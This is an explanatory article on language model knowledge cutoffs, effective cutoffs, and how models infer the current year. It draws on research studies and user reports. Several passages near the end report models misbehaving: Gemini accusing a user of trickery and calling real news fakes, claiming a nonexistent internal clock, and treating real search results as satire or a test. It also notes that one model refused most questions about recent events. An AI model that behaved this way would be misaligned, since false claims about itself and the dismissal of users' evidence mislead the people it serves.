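# Knowledge Cutoffs and Language Models' Outdated Picture of the World

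## What a knowledge cutoff is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on these models. Nearly everything a model can state about the world comes from text that its developer gathered before training it, and the knowledge cutoff is the date at which that text ends. People then use the model for months or years, while governments fall, companies rename their products and doctors revise their guidelines. The model is not automatically updated to reflect these changes, so it can give an answer that was correct when somebody wrote it down but is wrong when a user reads it.

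### How a model comes to have a cutoff

Building a language model begins with collecting text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) describes the corpus for Claude Opus 5, a model that went on the European market on 23 July 2026, as containing more than ten trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images. Part of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and part from Anthropic's own crawler, a program that visits websites and copies their content. Anthropic also licensed some datasets from their owners, acquired printed texts, used conversations from users who had allowed it, and added synthetic text generated by other models. Anthropic writes that the datasets have "varying publication and cut-off dates", so the single date that a developer announces is a simplification.

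The next stage is pretraining, which is long and expensive. The training program gives the model a stretch of text and has it predict the next token. It compares the prediction with the token that followed, then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces, to make the right token more probable. It repeats this across the whole corpus. Facts enter the weights as a by-product. A model predicts the end of "the capital of France is" better if its weights encode the answer, and after enough such sentences they do. The fact is spread across many weights that also have other functions, with no date attached and no note of when to check it again.

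After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is not yet much good at answering questions. Post-training, a shorter stage, turns it into an assistant. The developer trains the model on sample requests with good replies, and on judgements about which of two replies people prefer. Post-training can add knowledge, but it mostly shapes how the model behaves, and most of what the model can tell a user about the world dates from pretraining.

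The developer then tests and releases the model, after which its weights stay fixed in ordinary use. If a user corrects a mistake, the model can use the correction for the rest of the conversation because it is part of the text the model is processing. A new conversation starts from the same weights. With the user's permission, the exchange may be used to train a later model, but that does not change the current one.

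When a model seems to a user to have caught up with the news, it has therefore often been replaced. On 8 October 2026, according to Google's release notes for programmers, the company withdrew its model Gemini 3.7 Flash and began to route every request for it to the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. Programs that still requested the old model by name then received answers from a different set of weights. Two products can also share one set of weights. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and kept Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners, and the two have different safeguards but the same weights. Because a cutoff belongs to the weights rather than the product name, both have the same cutoff.

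### Release lag and knowledge age

The reported cutoff of a model is the date at which its developer says the training data ends. The release lag is the time between that date and the model's release. Some lag is unavoidable, since pretraining, post-training and testing all take time. The knowledge age is the time between the cutoff and the moment at which somebody uses the model, so that

knowledge age = release lag + time since release.

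Anthropic's specification page, *Claude Fable 5.1*, lists a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September 2026 for the model. Developers usually name only a month, so counting from its last day, 30 June, gives a release lag of two months. If someone asks the model a question on 1 September 2027, a year after its release, its knowledge age is fourteen months. The model could well still be in use then, as Anthropic has undertaken not to retire it before that day. Events from those fourteen months are missing from the weights, including those from July and August 2026, before the model was released.

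The same calculation gives a very different result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google released a preview of it on 19 February 2026, with a cutoff of January 2025, so the release lag was almost thirteen months. Exactly a year after release, its knowledge would be twenty-five months old. Both models would have been on the market for a year, so a user who judged them by their release dates would expect them to be equally up to date.

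Version numbers are also a poor guide to how recent a model's knowledge is. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the same cutoff as Fable 5.1, June 2026, although it came out about ten weeks later. Anthropic had improved the model without updating its knowledge, so Fable 5.2 was more out of date at release than Fable 5.1 had been. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days apart, but their cutoffs are only 18 days apart.

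### The cutoffs of current models

The table gives the dates for seven models in use at the end of 2026. If a cutoff names only a month, it is taken to be the end of that month. All spans are rounded to whole months.

| Model | Released | Reported cutoff | Release lag | Knowledge age on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 19 February 2026 | January 2025 | 13 months | 22 months |
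| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | January 2026 | 4 months | 10 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | June 2026 | 2 months | 5 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | March 2026 | 5 months | 8 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 4 months | 7 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months | 5 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 18 May 2026 | 6 months | 7 months |

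Most of these dates come from the developers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives both dates for that model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the cutoff of 30 April, and Google's release notes cover the release of the two Gemini models. The cutoff of GPT-6.2 Astra comes instead from TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a directory of business software, and Rojas (2026) reported the model's release in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. The release date of Claude Fable 5.2 comes from "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026", by the research organisation Epoch AI. Google later released Gemini 4 Argon, which is more capable than either Gemini model in the table, on 13 October 2026.

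The remaining dates, the release of GPT-6 Astra and the cutoff of Gemini 3.1 Pro, come from a public tracker. *How stale is your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026) lists release dates and cutoffs for 20 models from eight developers, last checked on 16 September 2026. It gives a published cutoff for only ten of them. It has none for any model from Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, or for Meta's two newest models, although Meta had published one for the older Llama 4. Jozefiak notes that a blank means only that the date was not clear from the documents checked. For example, the tracker has no cutoff for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model card (a developer's short technical description of a model), gives March 2026. At least eleven of the 20 models therefore had a published cutoff, which still leaves many widely used models whose users cannot easily find out how old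 the models' knowledge is.

Even a published date can need interpreting. According to the same model card, the knowledge of Gemini 3.8 Flash may stop at January 2025 in some domains, in line with the rest of the Gemini 3 family and fourteen months before the headline date. Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, one for the end of the training data and one for what it calls reliable knowledge. The two coincide for Fable 5.1 but differ for the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of Haiku 4.5's training data, while the comparison table on the Fable 5.1 page, which uses reliable knowledge, gives February 2025. Claude Opus 5 has a stated cutoff of May 2026, yet Anthropic went on collecting some of its training data until July. These figures need not conflict, because a page that a crawler copies in July may be ten years old,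 and a developer may gather material for post-training long after pretraining has begun. But they show that the reported cutoff is an outer limit at best, and that the effective cutoff, the date that a model's knowledge of a particular subject matches best, may be well before it.

Asking a model for its cutoff date is an unreliable way to find it. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a comparison of cutoffs against developers' own documents, warns that models often get the answer wrong, and cites the maintainers of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, who have called such answers unreliable. People write about a model after its release, so its training text contains almost nothing about it, and the model has to guess unless the developer supplies the date separately. Users can draw odd conclusions from these answers. In May 2026, a user reported in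 the forum post *Stealth Model Swap?* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had given its cutoff as June 2024, and suspected the company of quietly substituting an older model. A wrong guess would explain the answer equally well, and a single post cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Three kinds of error

A model with old knowledge can go wrong in three ways, each of which needs a different fix. For example, a programmer in December 2026 might switch off web search and use GPT-6 Astra, which has a cutoff of 30 April, to write software that connects to Google's models.

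In the simplest case, the model lacks a new fact. The programmer asks how to use Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, which turns text into speech. Google released it on 22 September 2026, nearly five months after the cutoff, so the weights contain nothing about it. With luck, the model replies that it does not recognise the name, but it may make something up instead.

The model can also state a stale fact, one that was true when the training text was written but no longer is. Suppose the programmer asks for code that reads a reply from Google's Interactions API, which lets other software send requests to Gemini. When Google launched the API in December 2025, the reply was labelled "outputs". On 6 May 2026, six days after the model's cutoff, Google announced that the label would change to "steps" and that the old format would be removed on 8 June. GPT-6 Astra could only have learned the old label from its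 training text, so code that uses what it learned would have worked in April but fails in December.

Finally, the model can get today's date wrong. The programmer asks for a chart of the past six months, and the model assumes it is still spring 2026 and labels the months from November 2025 to April 2026. This can happen even if the model's facts about Google and its software are all current. The error also affects anything else that depends on the date, such as a person's age or whether a deadline has passed. Telling the model the date should fix this error but would do little for the previous one, because a model told that it is December 2026 still has "outputs" in its weights.

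Of the first two errors, the stale fact is harder for a user to notice. Someone who asks about a new product already knows that it exists, so they will notice if the model admits ignorance, and even an invented answer may look odd beside what they know. A question that runs into a stale fact usually contains no hint of anything new. The user asks who runs a company or what dose of a drug is safe, and gets a specific, fluent answer that reads just like the correct answers before and after it. A quick check may not help either, because the old statement was once true and plenty of old web pages still repeat it. The programmer gets a warning that a patient or voter with an outdated answer does not, because software that looks for the wrong label breaks and somebody investigates.

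The usual remedy is retrieval, fetching documents, for example by web search, and adding them to the model's input before it answers. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so the model has the fetched pages only for that conversation. As Jozefiak points out, it starts the next one from the old cutoff again.

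## Why a model's knowledge ends earlier than its stated cutoff

Most of a model's training data is older than its stated cutoff, and on many subjects there is so much older text that the model's knowledge fits an earlier date better. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) calls this date the effective cutoff. The paper defines it separately for each source, as the date of the version of that source that the model matches most closely, so a model can have different effective cutoffs for Wikipedia and tax law. It gives the example of a person who takes tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, unaware that the tax code it learned dates from 2022.

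### Dating a model by its Wikipedia pages

Wikipedia suits this kind of measurement because it keeps the past versions of every page. Cheng and colleagues downloaded 85 monthly versions, from April 2016 to April 2023, of each of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited pages. They then measured how familiar each version was to a given model.

Their measure was perplexity. As a model works through a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities it assigned to the n tokens that did come next, then

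perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n).

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2 on that text, and if the probabilities are all one tenth, the perplexity is 10. Pretraining raises the probability a model gives to its training text, and repetition raises it further, so a low perplexity suggests that the training data contained the same wording, or something close to it, many times. Suppose a town elected a new mayor in 2021. A model trained mainly on older copies of the town's page will probably give the old mayor's name a higher probability than the new one's, and its perplexity will be lower on the older versions of the page.

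The researchers computed each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version of the 5,000 pages. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and averaged the rest. They rescaled these averages so that a model's lowest month was 0 and its highest was 1, and took the lowest month as the effective cutoff. The low point is often a broad dip, so they advise reading it as a range of dates.

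The method worked on models whose training data implied a clear cutoff. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J are three early open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, repeated three times. All three had their lowest perplexity at March 2020. The date was the same for small and large Pythia models. On *New York Times* articles, which hardly change once published, perplexity began to rise in early 2020, when the Pile's web text ends.

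RedPajama, a public attempt to reproduce the training data of Meta's LLaMA, gave a very different result. The data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the RedPajama model's perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019, nearly four years earlier. The date of the newest Wikipedia text in the data was therefore a poor guide to how current the model's knowledge was.

### Old text in new crawls

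Because the RedPajama data is public, Cheng and colleagues could look for the reason. They indexed nearly four trillion tokens from the training sets of several models and searched them for passages resembling each of the 5,000 pages. They matched each passage to the most similar monthly version of the page, and discarded it if the two still differed by at least a fifth of the passage's length. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text they found in RedPajama came from versions older than 2023. The largest share dated from around mid-2019, the period with the lowest perplexity.

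Most of this old text came from the web archive Common Crawl, which copies pages regardless of when they were last updated. Many websites also republish Wikipedia articles and never update them, so a crawl from 2023 contains versions of Wikipedia pages going back to 2016. The developers of Falcon, another open model, built a web dataset that excluded Wikipedia's own site. A model trained on that dataset alone still had an effective cutoff of around January 2020 for Wikipedia, because it had learned from the copies on other sites.

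Developers try to remove repeated text, a step known as deduplication, but their programs miss many copies. The Falcon data contains two versions of the Wikipedia article on the Qing dynasty that share a long passage, identical except for footnote numbers such as [147] in one and [148] in the other. Two copies of the article on the actress Natalie Portman survived in another dataset because their line breaks differed. RedPajama's web text still contained the same passage about the actor Adam Sandler ten times after its developers had removed repeated paragraphs. The official copy of Wikipedia usually contributes each page once, in its newest version, while the rest of the web contributes many copies of older versions.

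A comparison between two versions of Pythia, one trained on the original Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy, supports this explanation. Deduplication removed the deliberate extra copies of the 2020 Wikipedia but left older versions scattered through the web text, so the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia moved earlier. This suggests that a developer who wants a recent effective cutoff can deliberately repeat the newest version in the training data.

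Stricter control over the dates of training text also helps. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models from scratch, each on text available up to the end of a different year from 2013 to 2024. Each model's perplexity began to rise at its own cutoff. These models have only 1.3 billion weights each and learned from about 100 billion tokens, a hundredth or less of what a large commercial model gets. Dating every page in a commercial model's corpus would be much harder.

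Perplexity is limited evidence of which facts a model will state, because it measures how well the model predicts a particular wording. A model may have the lowest perplexity on the 2019 version of a page and still give the 2023 answer when asked. It learned from both versions, and the balance of old and new text is only one of the factors that determine which answer it gives.

### The thinly covered last months

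Even a corpus with no stale copies would cover recent events poorly, because people keep writing about an event for years. News reports appear within hours, but court rulings, textbooks, histories and academic papers come later. A crawl made in June 2026 contains most of what people will ever write about an election in 2016, but only a small part of what they will write about one in May 2026.

Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found some evidence for this in *Total Recall?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for past values of US economic growth, inflation, unemployment and industrial production, repeating each question ten times and averaging the answers. The model was very accurate on unemployment and inflation in recent decades, but much less so on the quarterly swings in growth and industrial production. Its typical error, measured over a moving window of six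 quarters, rose fairly steadily through the year before its stated cutoff of April 2024 and roughly doubled for most of the statistics.

Crane and colleagues suggest, only as a possibility, that training text becomes sparse in those last months, partly because books and papers have yet to appear. Their samples are small. The last window also runs to June 2024, and the government had not published figures for that quarter by April, so some of the final rise reflects numbers the model could not have learned, but this cannot explain the earlier part of the rise.

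### Dating a model by the news

Computing perplexity requires the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, which companies that sell access to their models often withhold. Researchers can instead examine a model's choice of verb tense, or ask it about dated events, which works on any model that can answer. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built a large test from questions about dated events, *LLMLagBench*, at the University of Lodz. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them, and hand-picked 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the event. They keep these questions secret so that no developer can train on them, but a similar published example asks who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024 (Brian Thompson, the head of an insurance company).

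They told each model to answer "I don't know" if it did not know. A second model then scored every answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and its scores agreed well with those of two human markers on a sample of 500 questions. The researchers sorted the scores by date and used a program to find changepoints, dates at which the average score shifts abruptly. The program divides the timeline into stretches so that the scores within each vary as little as possible, and it adds a penalty for every extra division so that it does not mark a changepoint at every week of low scores.

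For some of the 35 models, the result matched the developer's stated cutoff. xAI's Grok-4 averaged 1.67 out of 2 on events up to its stated cutoff, November 2024, and then its scores fell in two steps within a few weeks. When Grok-4 was asked for its cutoff, its answer was about a year too early. Scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o also fell at its stated cutoff, October 2023. But the average for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, dropped from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before the stated cutoff that Pęzik and colleagues list for it.

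However, a model's score can fall either because it lacks the knowledge or because it declines to answer. Post-training teaches many models to decline questions about recent events, and a model that declines scores zero even if its weights contain the answer. The researchers therefore counted refusals too. After its score dropped, GPT-OSS-120B still attempted about two thirds of the questions and got most of them wrong, which is good evidence that it lacked the knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of questions about events after December 2024, so its score for that period is much weaker evidence of what it had learned.

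Many models had more than one changepoint. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Google's Gemma 3 27B also had a small drop in February 2023 and a large one in May 2024. Pęzik and colleagues call these partial cutoffs and suggest that they may reflect phases of training, such as a long initial phase on data up to early 2023 followed by a lighter update with newer text.

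Their own results give a reason to doubt this. Eleven of the models, from nine companies, had their first changepoint on either 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a phase of training within a week of each other, so the cause was more likely something that affected all the models. For example, the questions about later events may have been harder, or the web sources that all the companies draw on may have offered less material. Harder questions would hurt a model with patchy knowledge more than one with thorough knowledge, which would fit the fact that Grok-4 and GPT-4o show no such drop. The early changepoints are therefore weak evidence about how companies trained their models, and the later ones are a better guide to where a model's knowledge ends. The later ones also often fell before the stated cutoff, by three months for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, five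 for Llama 4 Scout and seven for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Whether newer models show the same gap

The models in *Dated Data* are now old, and newer ones have overtaken most of those in *LLMLagBench*. For models released in 2026, the best evidence comes from finance, where researchers need to know whether a model that "predicts" last year's share prices has memorised them. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, on economic statistics, policy, industries and market prices in China and the United States. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. They fitted a line to the monthly scores that starts flat at a high level, declines steadily, then flattens at a low level. They took the first month at the low level as the end of the model's knowledge.

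Four older models, released too early to know any of the answers, also answered the same questions, as a check on whether the later questions were harder. Between the first and last four months of the test period, the older models' average score fell by only three to five percentage points, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by 50.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, ran a similar test on somewhat older models, using 2,226 American economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. They took a model's knowledge to end in the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above the midpoint between its accuracy on data from 2015 to 2020 and the accuracy of guessing. The table compares the results of the three question-based tests with the developers' stated cutoff dates.

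| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured end of knowledge | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | April–June 2021 | Qian and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | January–March 2023 | Qian and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | July–September 2024 | Qian and colleagues |
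| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |

In this table, the gap has closed for the newest models, and the two most recent OpenAI models have measured dates later than their stated cutoffs. OpenAI's stated dates appear cautious, since the company discloses that it collected some of Astra's training data as late as August 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the measured date matches Anthropic's date for reliable knowledge, not the later date when its training data ends.

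The agreement is looser than it looks because Li and colleagues date the cutoff to the end of the decline in a model's scores. Claude Haiku 5.5's scores reached their low level in June 2026, its stated cutoff, but they had been falling since October 2025, as one would expect if there is little text about recent months. The date also varied by subject, with the model's knowledge of market movements ending in March 2026 and its knowledge of economic policy in August. The result for Gemini 3.8 Flash rests on a drop of just ten points, so the model knew few of these facts even from its best months.

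The estimated end of a model's knowledge depends at least as much on the test method as on the model. Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge ends in mid-2021 when tested on economic figures, but in September 2023 when tested on news events. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) asked the model how particular companies fared on particular dates and measured the probability it gave to "up" or "down" rather than "unknown". That probability collapsed at the stated cutoff, December 2023. But their measure captures whether a model offers an answer rather than whether the answer is correct, and Qian and colleagues found that Llama went on claiming to know economic figures for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing. Exact monthly figures are also harder to learn than headline news, so a weaker model's accuracy may fall on them first.

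None of these newer studies repeated the Wikipedia test. A question about inflation in May 2026 can show that a model learned something from that month's text, while the Wikipedia test shows which version of a page influenced the model most. A model could know May's inflation figure even if most of its knowledge of a town, a law or a piece of software still came from 2022. Models already differed in 2024, when Cheng and colleagues found much earlier effective cutoffs for Llama 2 and Mistral than for Google's Gemma. Whether old versions still have the most influence on 2026 models is unknown.

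### What a user can infer from a published cutoff

A model's knowledge can run a few months past its published cutoff, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the release date is a firmer limit. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers rarely change the weights of a given version after release, so any later information must have reached the model through its input. A researcher who needs to be sure that an outcome was not in a model's training data should therefore choose outcomes from after the release.

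Most users worry that the model knows too little. They can take the cutoff as a rough guide to the last events the model may have learned about, but should expect patchy coverage of most of the year before it. For anything that people revise repeatedly, such as tax rules, medical guidelines or software manuals, the version the model learned best may be years older than the cutoff.

Qian and colleagues advise people who test financial forecasts to measure a model on dated facts from their own field. Other users can do a simpler version by turning off web search and asking about developments whose dates and details they already know, starting at the stated cutoff and working backwards until the answers become reliable. A handful of questions will give only a rough date. Even with 200 questions a month, Li and colleagues could only place the end of Claude Haiku 4.5's knowledge between July 2024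 and April 2025.

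## How a model judges what year it is

A model's weights contain no clock, so if the input does not include today's date, the model has to infer a date from its training text, which ended months or years earlier. The model may state the inferred year when somebody asks, or imply it by putting some events in the past tense and others in the future. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured both behaviors in open models and found that models learn them at different stages of training, and that changing one usually leaves the other unchanged.

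### The year in a model's verbs

A model's associative year is the year implied by its choice of tense. To find it, the researchers gave each model the opening "In [year] there" for a long run of years and recorded the next-word probabilities. A model gives more probability to "was" or "were" after "In 1960 there", and to "is", "are" or "will" after a year far in the future. The researchers counted present and future forms together because English often uses the present tense for future events ("In 2025 there is an election scheduled"). For years between 1950 and 2050, these five verbs accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average in every model.

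A model's associative year is the first year for which it gives the present and future forms combined a higher probability than the past forms. For example, if a model gives the past forms 60% and the present and future forms 35% for 2022, then 40% and 55% for 2023, its associative year is 2023.

The tests covered 13 base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. The associative year differed from the end of the pretraining data by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was one or two years early in eight, and was one year late in one. Adding a month to the prompt ("In 2022 May there") reduced the average error to nine months. More than half of the remaining error came from one model, OLMo 2 7B, which gave January 2029.

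The wording of the prompt made little difference. The researchers also scored whole sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2022" and "The mood is celebratory in 2022". The probabilities of both versions rose as the year approached the cutoff and dropped sharply there.

Models appear to learn the associative year from simple patterns in their training text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo 2 models, so the researchers could count how often each verb followed "In [year] there". OLMo 2 is pretrained first on a large web corpus and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen one. The verbs switched from mostly past tense to mostly present and future tense at 2020 in the first corpus and at 2024 in the second. From the first stage to the second, the 7B model's associative year moved from 2022 to 2024, and the smaller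 1B model's moved from 2021 to 2023. Post-training left both largely unchanged.

In OLMo 2 7B, the researchers found a single direction in the model's internal numbers, at the last token of the year, that encodes whether the year is past or future. When they copied the value along this direction from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, the tense changed to match the first year. Copying the value along a randomly chosen direction had no such effect. They compare this to the way models recall facts, with the year as the subject and the tense as a learned fact about it.

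A model with a recent associative year can still give outdated facts. The researchers asked the OLMo 2 models for the latest instance of 18 things that change over time, including the host of the Summer Olympics and the prime minister of the United Kingdom. The base models gave the answer that was correct at their cutoff for only 4% of the prompts. For 81% they gave an answer that had been correct earlier, and for the rest they gave one that had never been correct.

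### Why perplexity gives an earlier date

The study also applied the perplexity method to the same 13 models. This method dates a model by the version of Wikipedia it predicts best. Its dates missed the end of the pretraining data by 2.71 years on average, about three times as much as the associative year did. Van Adrichem and colleagues treat the difference as error, which is fair if the aim is to find when the training data ends.

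But Cheng and colleagues designed the method to find the effective cutoff, which can be much earlier. For the five models trained on the Pile, it correctly dates the copy of Wikipedia they learned from, but this counts as a six-month miss in the comparison because other text in the Pile runs to September 2020. RedPajama's four-year miss comes from old copies of Wikipedia pages. Much of the 2.71 years therefore probably reflects the age of the repeated text, though some may be noise.

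The comparison also applies the Wikipedia test to five newer models, all with training data that ends in December 2023. The best-matching versions of Wikipedia were from between September 2018 and November 2020. For Llama 3.1 8B the date was May 2019, although its associative year was 2022. The problem of old copies therefore persisted in this generation of models, at least among small ones. The tense test gives a better estimate of when the training text ends, but it would not show that a model's knowledge of a frequently revised page is several years older.

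### The year a model states

van Adrichem and colleagues measured the declarative year, the one a model gives when asked, with ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?" They averaged the ten answers and rounded the result. For base models, which continue a text rather than answer questions, they used openings such as "Today, the year is".

The base versions of OLMo 2 gave inconsistent answers about the current year. Their average answers ranged from 2011 to 2016, depending on model size and pretraining stage. At the end of pretraining, the 1B model's answers had a standard deviation of 15 years. The models assigned their chosen year a probability of only about 5%.

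Supervised fine-tuning, the step of post-training in which a model learns from sample requests with good replies, changed this. Both sizes of model now answered 2023 every time, with an average probability of more than half. Their pretraining data ended in 2023, which was also the most common year in the fine-tuning examples.

To separate the possible causes, the researchers retrained the 1B model on altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which took out all the years, the model still gave a consistent answer, but the answer was 2021, with a probability of only 19%. When they shifted every year in the examples by a fixed amount, the model's stated year shifted too, even to 2223. Fine-tuning teaches a model to answer consistently, and the dates in the examples largely determine which year it gives. A developer who reused old examples might therefore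 get a model that states an old year even though it had learned from new text.

Both years are estimates of when the training text ends, which is a poor estimate of when somebody will use the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out more than a year after its cutoff, so a model like it that gives its cutoff year as the current year is wrong from the day of its release. A model could make a better guess by adding the usual release lag and some time in use to its cutoff date. For a model with a cutoff of January 2025 and no other information, 2026 is a better guess than 2025.

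### Attempts to change the year

The researchers tried three ways of making a model treat a different year as the current one. The simplest was to write "The current year is [target year]" in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the user's first message. They tried this for every year from 1900 to 2250, on an ordinary fine-tuned model and on one that had seen a similar sentence throughout its fine-tuning. For the second, they tested the eight models whose fine-tuning data had shifted years. The third was knowledge editing, which changes selected weights directly. One edit targeted the statement "The current year is", and another targeted the links between years and tenses.

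The table shows how often each method produced exactly the target year in versions of OLMo 2 1B.

| Method | Stated year | Tense-based year |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, ordinary model | 50.7% of 351 | 1.4% of 351 |
| System prompt, model fine-tuned with a dated prompt | 94.6% of 351 | 1.7% of 351 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Editing the stated year | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
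| Editing the links between years and tenses | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

A sentence in the prompt is enough to change the date the model states, especially if its training included such sentences, but it has little effect on the tense the model uses. Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the tense a little further. The model with a target of 2041 reached 2040, but the one with a target of 1988 stayed at 2020. Editing the links between years and tenses brought the tense-based year within six years of every target, but the model still stated 2022 or 2023. No model received both edits, so it remains open whether both would work in a single model.

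The 1.7% success rate makes prompting look less useful than it would be in practice, because most of the target years were decades or centuries away. The tense-based year stayed between 2019 and 2030, so the six successes behind that rate must all have come from the twelve targets in that range. Some may have been luck, since the model's own associative year was in the same range. Most users need a shift of only a year or two, and for that a dated prompt may sometimes correct this model's tense, but not reliably.

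Using larger models did not solve the problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the prompting test on nine models from two more recent open families, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Qwen 3.5 27B stated the target year every time and used a tense consistent with it for 53.3% of the targets, the best result of any model. Qwen 3.5 9B also stated the year every time but used a consistent tense for only 1.1%. Gemma 3 27B did poorly on both measures, stating the year for 29.6% of the targets and using a consistent tense for 25.6%.

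A case from April 2025 may show the split in use. In *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, a post on Google's developer forum, Karl_Ernst described asking the model to review a long document. Gemini correctly gave the date as 3 April 2025, but then flagged the document for describing events from January to March 2025 as already over and suggested rewriting them as future possibilities. Giving the correct date while treating earlier events as still to come fits the findings on OLMo 2, but nobody has examined Gemini's weights to see whether the cause is the same.

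### When the evidence points to a later date

Models often drop a wrong guess about the year as soon as they see evidence against it, and the guess then does little harm, but several users have reported long arguments. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user noticed that the model's reasoning had attributed the 2025 dates in a script's output to a probable fault in the computer's clock. The user replied that it was 3 April 2025. The reasoning then listed possible explanations, including a test and a wrongly set clock, and rated a typing error most likely. Gemini answered that it was 3 April 2024 according to its "internal system clock", although it had no such clock. Another user in the thread looked for a network fault in the wrong place because the model kept attributing an incorrect date to the system.

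The best-known incident involved Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who got access to Gemini 3 a day before its release in November 2025. As BusinessGhana recounts, the model insisted it was still 2024 and accused Karpathy of trying to trick it. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, Gemini called them AI-generated fakes and described details that supposedly gave them away. Karpathy then realised that the model's search tool was off. With the tool on, Gemini found the same news, accepted the date and apologised.

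Karpathy had already supplied search results by hand, but Gemini changed its answer only after it got results through its own tool, which it apparently treated as more trustworthy than material from a user. That policy is often sensible, because some users deliberately give models false information, but it fails when the user is right and the model has no other way to check.

A model can misjudge the date even when it has search. In February 2026, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro about current events with search switched on and read its reasoning. The model found accurate reports about the US government, but its reasoning described them as satire or an alternate reality. For another question, its reasoning described the search results as simulated, part of a test of how it handled invented events. The model treated even the correct date in its input as a sign of a test. Its final answers were nearly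 always reasonable, so a user who had not opened the reasoning would have noticed little besides the delay.

Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt sets up a scenario that contradicts real-world facts, such as one in which crabs are fictional. A model can have trouble telling such a scenario from surprising news after its cutoff, because both contradict its training data. That data is right about crabs and out of date about the news, but the model has nothing else to judge either claim by.

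Other companies' models have made similar errors. ChatGPT, for example, denied that the United States had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. These reports are evidence that capable models can behave this way even when given the date. They don't show how often it happens, because people post conversations that are strange or funny, and nobody counts the ones in which a model accepts the date and carries on.

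These reports also all cover models that now have successors. In a 2026 forum post, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity described asking for help with a website. Gemini offered to add references about a war, but the links did not work. Its explanation was that it had taken 2026 for the future. The ordinary Gemini app gave the same user current, working links. None of the reports covers Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so it is unclear whether the newest models still make this mistake. The GPT and Claude models, at least, have more recent cutoffs than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they are missing much less recent information.

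### Why mistaking reality for fiction matters for safety

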